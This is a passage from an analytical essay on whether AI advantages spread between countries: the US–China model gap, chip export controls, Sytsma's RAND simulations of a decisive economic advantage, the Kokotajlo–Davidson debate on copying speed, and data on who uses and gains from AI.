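A thief who copied a model's trained parameters would close the gap immediately. This happened on a small scale in 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. The measured delays suggest that no Chinese company is selling a stolen copy of a leading American model, because such a copy would score as well as the original, but an army or intelligence service could be using one secretly. A stolen model would soon be out of date unless the thief learned how to train the next one.

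As AI becomes cheaper to run, older abilities spread even if no one copies a particular company. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A university or a small state can therefore run AI as capable as last year's best on equipment it can easily buy, if a suitable open-weight model exists.

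Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, but the difference depends on which models are compared. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI's costs were $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 45-fold difference. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Much of the 45-fold saving therefore comes from comparing a newer, more efficient model with an expensive older one.

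Future open-weight releases aren't guaranteed. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and it is hard to make money from a product that anyone can download. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed models. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, China might stay just as close to the frontier while countries that build no models fell much further behind.

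### Who has the chips

If the United States and China owned all the world's AI computing power, the 16-to-1 ratio would give the United States 94% and China 6%. Other countries own chips too, so the true shares are somewhat lower. China's share also depends on whether chips that its companies rent in Malaysia count as Chinese.

Production is even more lopsided. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a figure that must include chips designed in America but made in Taiwan. China can't buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 American rules have banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

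China makes up much of the shortfall with American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fell just below the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

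Renting is the largest channel, and most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take the trained model home.

### Export controls in late 2026

Washington loosened its policy in January 2026 by approving sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect Chinese chipmakers. The shortage of H200s in China has therefore been partly Beijing's choice. Washington tightened its policy in November.

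The November rule covers rented computing power. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch.

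That is low enough to affect serious training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training achieves 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need

9.7 × 10²⁴ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting small amounts of computing power in many unconnected data centres. This would work better for answering customers' questions than for training one large model, which needs thousands of chips working together.

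The rule can also apply to chips already installed. A foreign data centre that starts renting them to restricted companies may need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that some existing arrangements have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with American headquarters. Countries that the controls don't target will therefore find it harder to build their own computing capacity, while qualifying American companies can still build it there.

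The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removes an export control on the trained parameters of advanced models. The government now concentrates on the chips that models run on.

It is too early to see the rule's effect. If it halved China's computing power and distillation carried on as before, the delay would grow by 3.25 months, to just under ten, according to the calculation above. Much will depend on enforcement. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

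According to The Business Times, China's gains raise questions about how useful the controls are. But Chinese models might have been even closer without the controls, so a gap of six or seven months doesn't show that the controls failed. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay about the same or grow over the next two or three years. It is much less sure about the period after that, when China could be making better chips.

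### Keeping the strongest models for selected users

A company can also protect its lead by limiting who may use its best model. OpenAI restricted access to the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Companies usually do this to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools, but it also makes distillation harder, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use.

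Restricted models also make the published delays less informative. CAISI and AISI have tested some American models with their safeguards switched off, but they can only test what a company gives them, and METR's visit to Anthropic showed that the best models may still be unreleased. The best Chinese model probably trails the best American model, released or not, by more than any estimate in the table.

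The restriction works only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. After that, nobody can withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for these fixes before users receive the update. Defenders can expect a head start of several months, enough to repair important software if they begin at once, but probably not enough to replace old systems in hospitals and power stations.

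### Running a model for a whole economy

Matching a model on a test takes a few chips for a few hours. Using it across an economy means running millions of copies at once, every working day. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 20-hour network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, or $2.30 for each hour the work would take a person. At that price, an attempt at the work of ten million full-time employees would cost

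10 million × 2,000 hours × $2.30 = $46 billion a year.

GLM-5.2 completed only about a third of the attack, so completing all of it would cost more. A large country could still afford that, but it might not be able to get enough chips. Even Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

If China matched the best American model and each copy needed the same number of chips in both countries, the United States, with 16 times the computing power, could run 16 copies for every Chinese one. If the Chinese version needed only a quarter as many chips, the ratio would fall to four to one. Efficiency can make up for a lot of missing hardware, but American companies can copy an efficient design too, particularly if its developer publishes it. China also has to divide its smaller supply of chips between serving customers and training the next model.

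This is why a benchmark gap of a few months and a 16-fold gap in compute can coexist. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, warns against the opposite mistake. Qian writes that many people in Washington treat China's resources and ambitions as proof that it is winning, although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind.

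A shortage of chips limits most countries more than having to use slightly older models. The government of Kenya or Portugal can download a model about six months behind the leading ones and run it on its own servers, where no foreign company can switch it off. A few servers would be enough for a ministry's translation or tax audits. To offer the same model to every business in the country, the government would have to buy many more chips or rent them abroad, where the data centre's owner could cut off access.

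## Whether an early economic lead grows or fades

A country with far more chips than its rivals could use AI much more widely and spend the extra income on still more chips. Its lead might then grow even while rivals kept copying its models. Sytsma modelled this possibility for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In about half of his simulations, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Nearly all of those simulations assume that better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying can offset.

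### The gaps between a leader and a follower

Davidson's growth equation treats a country's output as a single number. Sytsma instead follows several gaps between two economies, which could be countries or blocs:

- **T**, technology: how productive each unit of labour is, human or AI.
- **D**, deployment: how widely the economy uses AI.
- **H**, hardware: how much AI its chips, data centres and power supply can run.
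- **K**, capital: machines, buildings and other equipment. This gap matters separately only when investment is slow.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.5 means the leader is 1.65 times as far along, and 4.6 means 100 times. The income gap, Y, combines them:

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

Owners of capital usually receive a 0.3 share of income, so if AI makes the leader's labour ten times as productive as the follower's, the leader's income is at first 10^(1−0.3) ≈ 5 times as high. Higher profits then attract investment to the leader, and the ratio rises to 10. Sytsma runs the model with instant investment and again with gradual investment.

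The leader begins with a head start that lasts from three months to two years. Once it has faded, three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in T = λ₁T + βD

change in D = λ₂D + ρT − τ(D − H)

change in H = λ₃H + μY

The τ term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. H then also replaces D in the first equation and in the income formula, because companies learn and earn only from the AI they run.

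| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | How fast a technology lead fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
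| τ | How tightly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λ₁ of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else acted on it. Sytsma based the range for λ₂ on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of people, and the range for λ₃ on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10%. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so he let them take any value from 0 to 1.

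### When a gap closes and when it widens

If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps close in the long run only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The product λ₁λ₂ measures how strongly the two leads fade, and βρ measures how strongly they reinforce each other. If both leads fade by about 20% a year, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. The leader's advantage then disappears if β and ρ are both 0.1, because βρ is 0.01 and so below 0.04, but the gap widens if both are 0.9, because βρ is 0.81. Sytsma finds three ways the gap can widen.

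In the research loop, λ₁ is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh copying. The second condition then fails because λ₂ is negative. With λ₁ at 0.1 and no other feedback, the technology gap doubles every seven years. The gap is a logarithm, so each doubling squares the leader's advantage. A 1.65-fold advantage grows to 2.7-fold after seven years, 7.4-fold after 14 and 55-fold after 21.

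**Learning from deployment.** A country that uses AI in many hospitals collects more data on the AI's mistakes than a country with a few trial sites. Its developers use the data to improve the system, and more hospitals then adopt it. Sytsma calls this cycle a flywheel. It can widen the gap between countries even when λ₁ is negative and rivals steadily copy the technology.

**Reinvested earnings.** When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy all the AI it wants, but it can spend its higher income on more chips. The gap then closes only if

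λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

A shortage of chips can therefore restrain the leader or protect it, depending on how much it reinvests. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, every lead fades at 15% a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λ₁λ₂ (0.0225), so the gap widens. With scarce hardware and instant investment, the corresponding figures are 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap closes, but it takes about 30 years to halve, which a follower would barely distinguish from a permanent lead.

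### How often the leader pulls far ahead

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He uses the term *DEA-100* for the extreme outcome, in which the gap is of the self-widening kind and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. A leader that then spent 10% of its income on hardware would invest ten times the follower's entire yearly output.

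A DEA-100 occurred in 2,024 runs. The share of runs that reached one ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. The gap tended to close in about 20% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start made the leader's eventual advantage larger but hardly affected whether the gap would widen, so even a lead of a few months may grow if the feedback is strong.

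In the remaining runs the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold, and after 20 years the leaders were on average only about 30% richer than their followers. So it is correct to say that the gap widens in four-fifths of runs, but this sounds more alarming than it should.

The research loop was present in 1,942 of the DEA-100 runs, or 96%. Reinvested earnings drove another 80, and learning from deployment (the flywheel) drove two. The flywheel is rarely the main driver because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then takes over. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article Sytsma wrote about the report, puts the median time to the 100-fold gap at about ten years with the research loop and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took three years.

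The figure of one-half depends heavily on the range for λ₁. Since that range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62% of the draws, or 2,500 runs, include a research loop. Roughly 78% of those reached a DEA-100, compared with 5.5% of the other 1,500. A reader who thinks a research loop of this kind is 20% likely, and accepts the rest of the model, should expect a DEA-100 with a probability of

0.20 × 78% + 0.80 × 5.5% ≈ 20%.

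The top of the range, 0.50, comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can:

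0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

He chose the quarter for simplicity. If copying removed 95% of the speed-up instead of 75%, the result would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the draws from −0.30 to 0.10 would include a research loop.

Using the result as a feedback rate is also questionable, because research that ran at a steady four times its old speed would add a fixed amount to the technology gap each year, while the model adds more every year. At 0.53 a year, even fixed additions would make the leader 200 times as advanced within a decade, so the distinction matters more for weaker feedback loops.

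### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma reran the DEA-100 cases with the follower taking action once the leader's income was five times its own. In what he calls *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows its research and its construction of data centres. *Ecosystem containment* is milder. The follower and its partners use technical standards, purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. This table gives the share of cases in which the leader no longer reached a 100-fold gap by year 20:

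| Follower's action | Research loop present | No research loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that a research loop resists intervention once it is well under way, but his results may reflect the policies he tested more than the loop's resistance. Weak, medium and strong denial reduce λ₁ by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Those reductions are large enough to cancel about 4%, 8% and 12% of the positive values he allowed, close to the 3%, 6% and 12% of cases that denial averted. So denial mostly failed because its effect was small compared with the loops it had to stop. The simulations don't show whether a policy strong enough to halve the leader's research speed would work, or whether any follower could carry one out.

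Sytsma also tested action at other stages. With a research loop, strong denial averted about a quarter of DEA-100s if the follower acted early, twice the share averted if it acted at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, which fits the cases with a research loop better than those without one. Without the loop, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early stages, and at a fivefold gap it averted three times as many DEA-100s as weak denial.

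A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions. Today the United States leads in AI and also controls much of the trade in chips. To practise full-stack denial, China would have to withhold something American AI companies couldn't replace. The Netherlands could do so with ASML's machines, at least for a while, but few countries have anything comparable.

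### If AGI can't replace every worker

Sytsma's most important simplification is that AI can take over any human job, which goes well beyond definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. He allows a unit of AI labour to be worth between one and 16 human workers. The upper figure is for a machine that works every hour of the week instead of 40 and is about four times as efficient. If people and AI are interchangeable, a country that doubles its AI workforce can nearly double its total labour, without being held back by tasks that only humans can do.

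In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption with the formula

labour = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here A is the amount of AI labour per unit of human labour, and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one can replace the other. He finds that imperfect substitution changes the size and timing of the income gap but doesn't rule out a DEA. However, he discusses only values of σ above 1, for which enough AI can make up for any shortage of people.

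Below 1, the answer changes completely. Suppose the follower has one unit of AI labour per worker and the leader has 100:

- If AI replaces people perfectly, the leader has 101/2 ≈ 50 times as much effective labour.
- If σ is 2, it has 121/4 ≈ 30 times as much.
- If σ is 0.5, it has 0.99/0.50 ≈ 2 times as much.

In the last case, the leader has so much AI that shortages of other inputs limit its output, as in a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but too few nurses. Better AI barely increases the leader's output, and the follower can nearly match it with much less AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies something like this case, at least for several decades. A DEA-100 therefore needs robots or some other way around human bottlenecks, even if the research loop is strong.

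For simplicity, Sytsma also assumes that the feedback rates never change. Copying might become more worthwhile as the gap grows, because the follower has more to learn. He acknowledges that the gap would then become very large but finite, instead of growing forever. He also assumes that AI companies never lose control of their systems, though losing control could suddenly destroy a lead.

The model also leaves out trade in goods and services. If the leader sold AI-made medicines to the follower, both would gain, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own AI. The follower in a DEA-100 could be several times richer than it is today, because the model only compares the two incomes with each other. AGI could spread to every country and a 100-fold gap could still leave most of them with very little economic weight.

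Sytsma suggests that China could gain a lasting advantage by deploying AI widely and building infrastructure quickly, even if it never has the best model. This is possible under his equations and consistent with Ding's history of technology. But only about one in 18 simulations without a research loop reached a DEA-100, so the simulations support this as a possibility rather than a likely outcome.

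### Copying at human speed

Sytsma holds fixed how much of the leader's progress its rivals can copy, but copying might not keep pace if AI made research much faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo considered a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought leaks and spying would be only a little faster than today, because they would still depend on ordinary people in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. He also expected that the leading AI project could live on its investors' money for about five years without selling the innovations that rivals wanted to copy. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

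The effect of a delay depends on how fast the technology is improving:

leader's advantage = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months and a rival is four months behind, the leader is twice as capable. If capability starts doubling every month and the rival is still four months behind, the leader is 2⁴ = 16 times as capable. But if the delay also shrinks to one month, the leader is again only twice as capable. Kokotajlo's conclusion requires the second case, in which research speeds up but copying doesn't.

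In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later admitted that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the field produces ten ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 300 secret ideas.

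Whether a leading project can build a large enough lead depends on how much of the progress is its own. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that speed up one after the other on the same slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, representing published research, the second car's delay shrinks a lot. He still thought a lead could last if one company did about 30% of the important research at the start. Leading companies now publish less than they once did, so his mistake of overlooking shared research probably weakens his argument less today than it did in 2019.

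In a more recent exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo added that replacing human researchers with AI would make leaks rarer. Once AI did all the sensitive work, no human employee would know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to hire or bribe. Foreign engineers could still buy a product and take it apart, but by the time they had copied it, the leader would be selling something much better.

### Why copying might keep up

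Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, expects copying to speed up mainly because AI would do the copying too. A rival with a product to examine or a published result to aim for starts with more information than the inventor had. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it would probably speed up reverse engineering at least as much.

He also expects a fast-growing economy to give rivals more to copy, because new products would appear more often and reach foreign buyers sooner. He thinks spies and hackers have probably contributed less to the spread of AI than products and published results have, so little would change if human spies disappeared.

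Much depends on whether the followers have strong AI of their own. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had superintelligent AI, copying could speed up almost as much as research. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous if AI improved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. He estimated that the leader would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. A German company using Chinese AI might well then be too slow to catch up.

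German companies could also rent the leader's AI. Davidson thinks this is likely if two American projects have similar capabilities, or if many companies sell services based on the same model. It is much less likely if a single company controls the best AI and uses it to develop its own products, because renting out the AI would help others copy those products.

AI could also speed up only part of the copying process. Suppose a four-month delay includes one month for steps that AI can't shorten, such as deliveries, construction and official approval. AI would speed up the other three months as much as it speeds up research.

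| Research speed | Doubling time | Leader's advantage if the whole delay stays at 4 months | If AI shortens 3 of the 4 months | If AI shortens the whole delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times faster | 1 month | 16 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 16 times faster | About a week | 65,536 | 27 | 2 |

Davidson's argument works well for a moderate acceleration, since a factor of 3.4 is close to the gap a seven-month delay creates today. At extreme speeds, even one month of unavoidable waiting leaves the follower far behind. But the same kinds of waiting would also slow the leader, because a company that must train each new model for several weeks can't double its capability every week for long.

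The measured delay between leading and open-weight models gives Kokotajlo some support. Epoch AI's average delay was slightly longer in early 2026 than in the years before, although AI was improving faster. If copying had sped up along with research, the delay should have shrunk. But chip shortages and decisions about which models to publish also affect the delay, and followers had only begun to use AI for their own research. The delay is therefore weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research for both leaders and followers.

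### What a temporary lead can buy

Even a large lead in AI could be temporary. Davidson expects a burst of software progress to run out eventually, after which followers could reach nearly the same level. The leader would keep an economic advantage only if it had used its months ahead to build enough factories, robots and chips.

Suppose a country with 25% of the world's productive capacity has six months alone with superintelligent AI, while everyone else's capacity stays the same. If its own capacity doubles once a year, it ends up with

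25 × 2^0.5 ≈ 35, against 75 for the rest of the world, or about 32% of the total.

If the leader's capacity doubles every month for six months, it grows to 25 × 2⁶ = 1,600 while its rivals' stays at 75, giving the leader 96% of the total. Kokotajlo thinks growth that fast is plausible, and that the leader might also sabotage its rivals before they caught up. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether physical capacity could double even every three months so soon after the burst. Robots are the main uncertainty, and time horizons and research productivity are weak evidence about them. A longer wait for superintelligence would give robotics more time to improve, so very fast physical growth is more plausible if AGI comes late.

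Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are therefore closely tied to forecasts of how far it will spread. The AI Futures Project expects early dates largely because it expects a strong research loop, the same condition that produces almost all of Sytsma's DEA-100s. People who expect AGI at mid-century usually think the loop will be weak or that institutions will adopt AI slowly. Either would give followers more time.

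The calendar date matters less than how fast AI is improving when AGI arrives. AGI could come by 2030 simply through a continuation of today's trends, and a rival four to eight months behind would then face a leader two to four times as capable, much as it does now. AGI could also come in 2045 and only then start a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A short delay would then leave a rival as far behind as in the fastest scenarios for 2030, although more countries might have enough chips to take part by then.

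## Where the economic gains are going so far

Figures on who gains from the AI in use in 2026 are early evidence of whether AI's benefits stay where companies build it. They don't prove who would gain from AGI, because today's AI falls short of most definitions of AGI. People in nearly every country now use chatbots, including many with no leading AI company. But the time AI saves is worth far more in rich countries, and most of the fees go to American companies.

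### Building and using AI within the United States

AI jobs in the United States are concentrated in a few metropolitan areas. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, compares 195 of these areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and business adoption. San Francisco and San Jose are far ahead in all three categories. The Bay Area has about 2% of the country's people but 13% of its AI job postings. A later Brookings article, *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, reports that 30 metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of the postings. Of the 195 areas, 79 do only moderately well in all three categories and 43 lag in several. Job postings probably understate how concentrated frontier model development is, because a bank's posting for an AI engineer can count as much as one from OpenAI.

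Generative AI use is spread much more evenly. Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used it in early 2026. The rates were 36.3% in Maryland, 35.7% in Utah and 35.3% in Texas, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, was slightly lower at 34.1% (Fortune, 2026), only 9% above the national rate.

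The divide between cities and the countryside is wider. In Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026), use averages 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties centred on small towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Use is especially high in college towns. Microsoft says this unevenness partly explains why the United States leads in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in adoption. It can't explain much, because the country would have ranked only 19th even if use everywhere had matched the metropolitan average.

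AI use may also even out across US states much sooner than jobs do. Brookings cites research by the economist Aakash Kalyani and colleagues, who found that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully across the country, and that the places that pioneer it keep its highest-skill jobs for decades. Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that per-person use of its Claude models could be equal across states in two to five years if recent trends continued. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten states with the highest use accounted for 38% of the per-person total, down from 40%, but the trade publication PPC Land noted that states were converging more slowly than before. Complete equality also seems unlikely while states have different mixes of jobs, since those with more computer and mathematical workers use Claude more.

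So far, a region's lead in building AI has put its neighbours at little disadvantage in using it, but they have much less of the highly paid work.

### Adoption between countries

The countries that use AI most don't build the leading models. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Spanish news agency EFE in *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el* (2026). The United States was still 21st in the world, at 33.0%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. South Korea gained the most in a single quarter, rising from 37.1% to 40.6%.

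The table combines EFE's figures with those in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North is roughly the rich countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
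| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| South as a share of North | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the South's figure has stayed at nearly the same fraction of the North's, because both are growing at similar rates from different starting points. That fraction is close to the 53% that WIPO found for earlier technologies, although WIPO measured something different.

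Most AI users already live in the Global South, because it has so many more people. If *n* is the North's share of the world's working-age population, the latest figures imply

28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8, so *n* ≈ 0.21.

The North therefore has about 21% of working-age people and 32% of AI users. The South has the other 68%.

These figures are estimates. Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products and adjusts for access to devices and mobile phone use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). In countries where few people use Microsoft software, the result depends more on the adjustments. Our World in Data warns that some countries are given a regional average, and that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China (*Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). The measure also counts people rather than the amount of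 work they do with AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day.

### Why fewer people use AI in poorer countries

Internet access explains a large part of the gap. About 90% of people in the Global North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026, which narrows the gap from 12 points to about 7. This comparison is rough because Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use. The South also has less reliable electricity and fewer people with basic digital skills. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI.

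Language affects AI use even among people who are online. After allowing for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. Better models can reduce this obstacle without new cables or power stations. The gap between English and Japanese scores on a broad knowledge test was 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for GPT-4o. Japan's share of AI users then grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and South Korea's grew by 43%. Government policy and new products may explain some of this growth, but the timing supports the view that AGI could spread more easily than earlier technologies, at least among people who already have phones and electricity.

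China is the largest gap in the international data, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there and Microsoft has data on only part of the market. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published an unusually ambitious "AI+" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's figures, because a household with a smart television could count towards them even if nobody there used a chatbot. But they show that the government wants wide use as well as better models, a strategy that Ding's history supports.

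### How intensively countries use AI

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring the amount of use. The index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the combined working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

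Richer countries generally use Claude more. Anthropic found that 1% more income per person went with 0.7% more use. On that relationship, a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use per person:

10^0.7 ≈ 5.

Income doesn't fully explain the differences in AI use between countries, since the United States is richer than Spain but had a lower share of AI users in Microsoft's data. The differences have also grown recently. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the sum of all countries' per-person use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier.

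Claude use is a poor stand-in for all AI use because Claude is especially popular with programmers. About 30% of the Claude users surveyed by Anthropic (2026) worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Countries with many software companies will therefore look more advanced on the index than they would if it covered every chatbot.

People in rich and poor countries also use AI for different things. Anthropic found that the poorest countries had the highest rates of use for coursework, while people in rich countries had more personal conversations. EFE reports a similar pattern in Microsoft's data, with more learning in the South and more searches for information in the North. Learning could eventually raise output by improving skills, but it adds little in the year it takes place. This is one reason a count of users may exaggerate how much poor countries have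 gained so far.

### The value of time saved

In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Fan and Nguyen (2026) tried to estimate the monetary value of AI use. They matched each conversation in Anthropic's records of Claude use to a type of work. For each task, they multiplied the number of conversations by the hours saved and by the local hourly wage for that occupation, then scaled the result up to cover other companies' AI.

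For example, Claude estimated that modifying existing software takes a person 3.54 hours alone and 0.30 hours with AI. Fan and Nguyen put the number of such conversations at 34.2 million a week. At the American wage of $50.89 an hour for computing jobs, the saving would be

34.2 million × 3.24 hours × $50.89 × 52 weeks ≈ $293 billion a year.

The time AI saved across all tasks in 86 countries was worth $2.7 trillion a year, valued at each country's own wages. High-income countries received 96% of it. The saving equalled 4.2% of GDP in those countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. People in poor countries use AI less, and mostly for a narrow range of jobs. Low wages alone can't explain why the saving is a smaller share of GDP there, because GDP is low too.

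The total is very uncertain, ranging from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about Claude's use and market share. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and nobody timed the tasks to check. The market share was measured among business customers, but the conversations come from the consumer version of Claude. Saving time also may not increase output, since an employee who finishes early may do no extra work. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys in four rich countries in which most firms reported no measurable effect from AI on productivity or employment so far.

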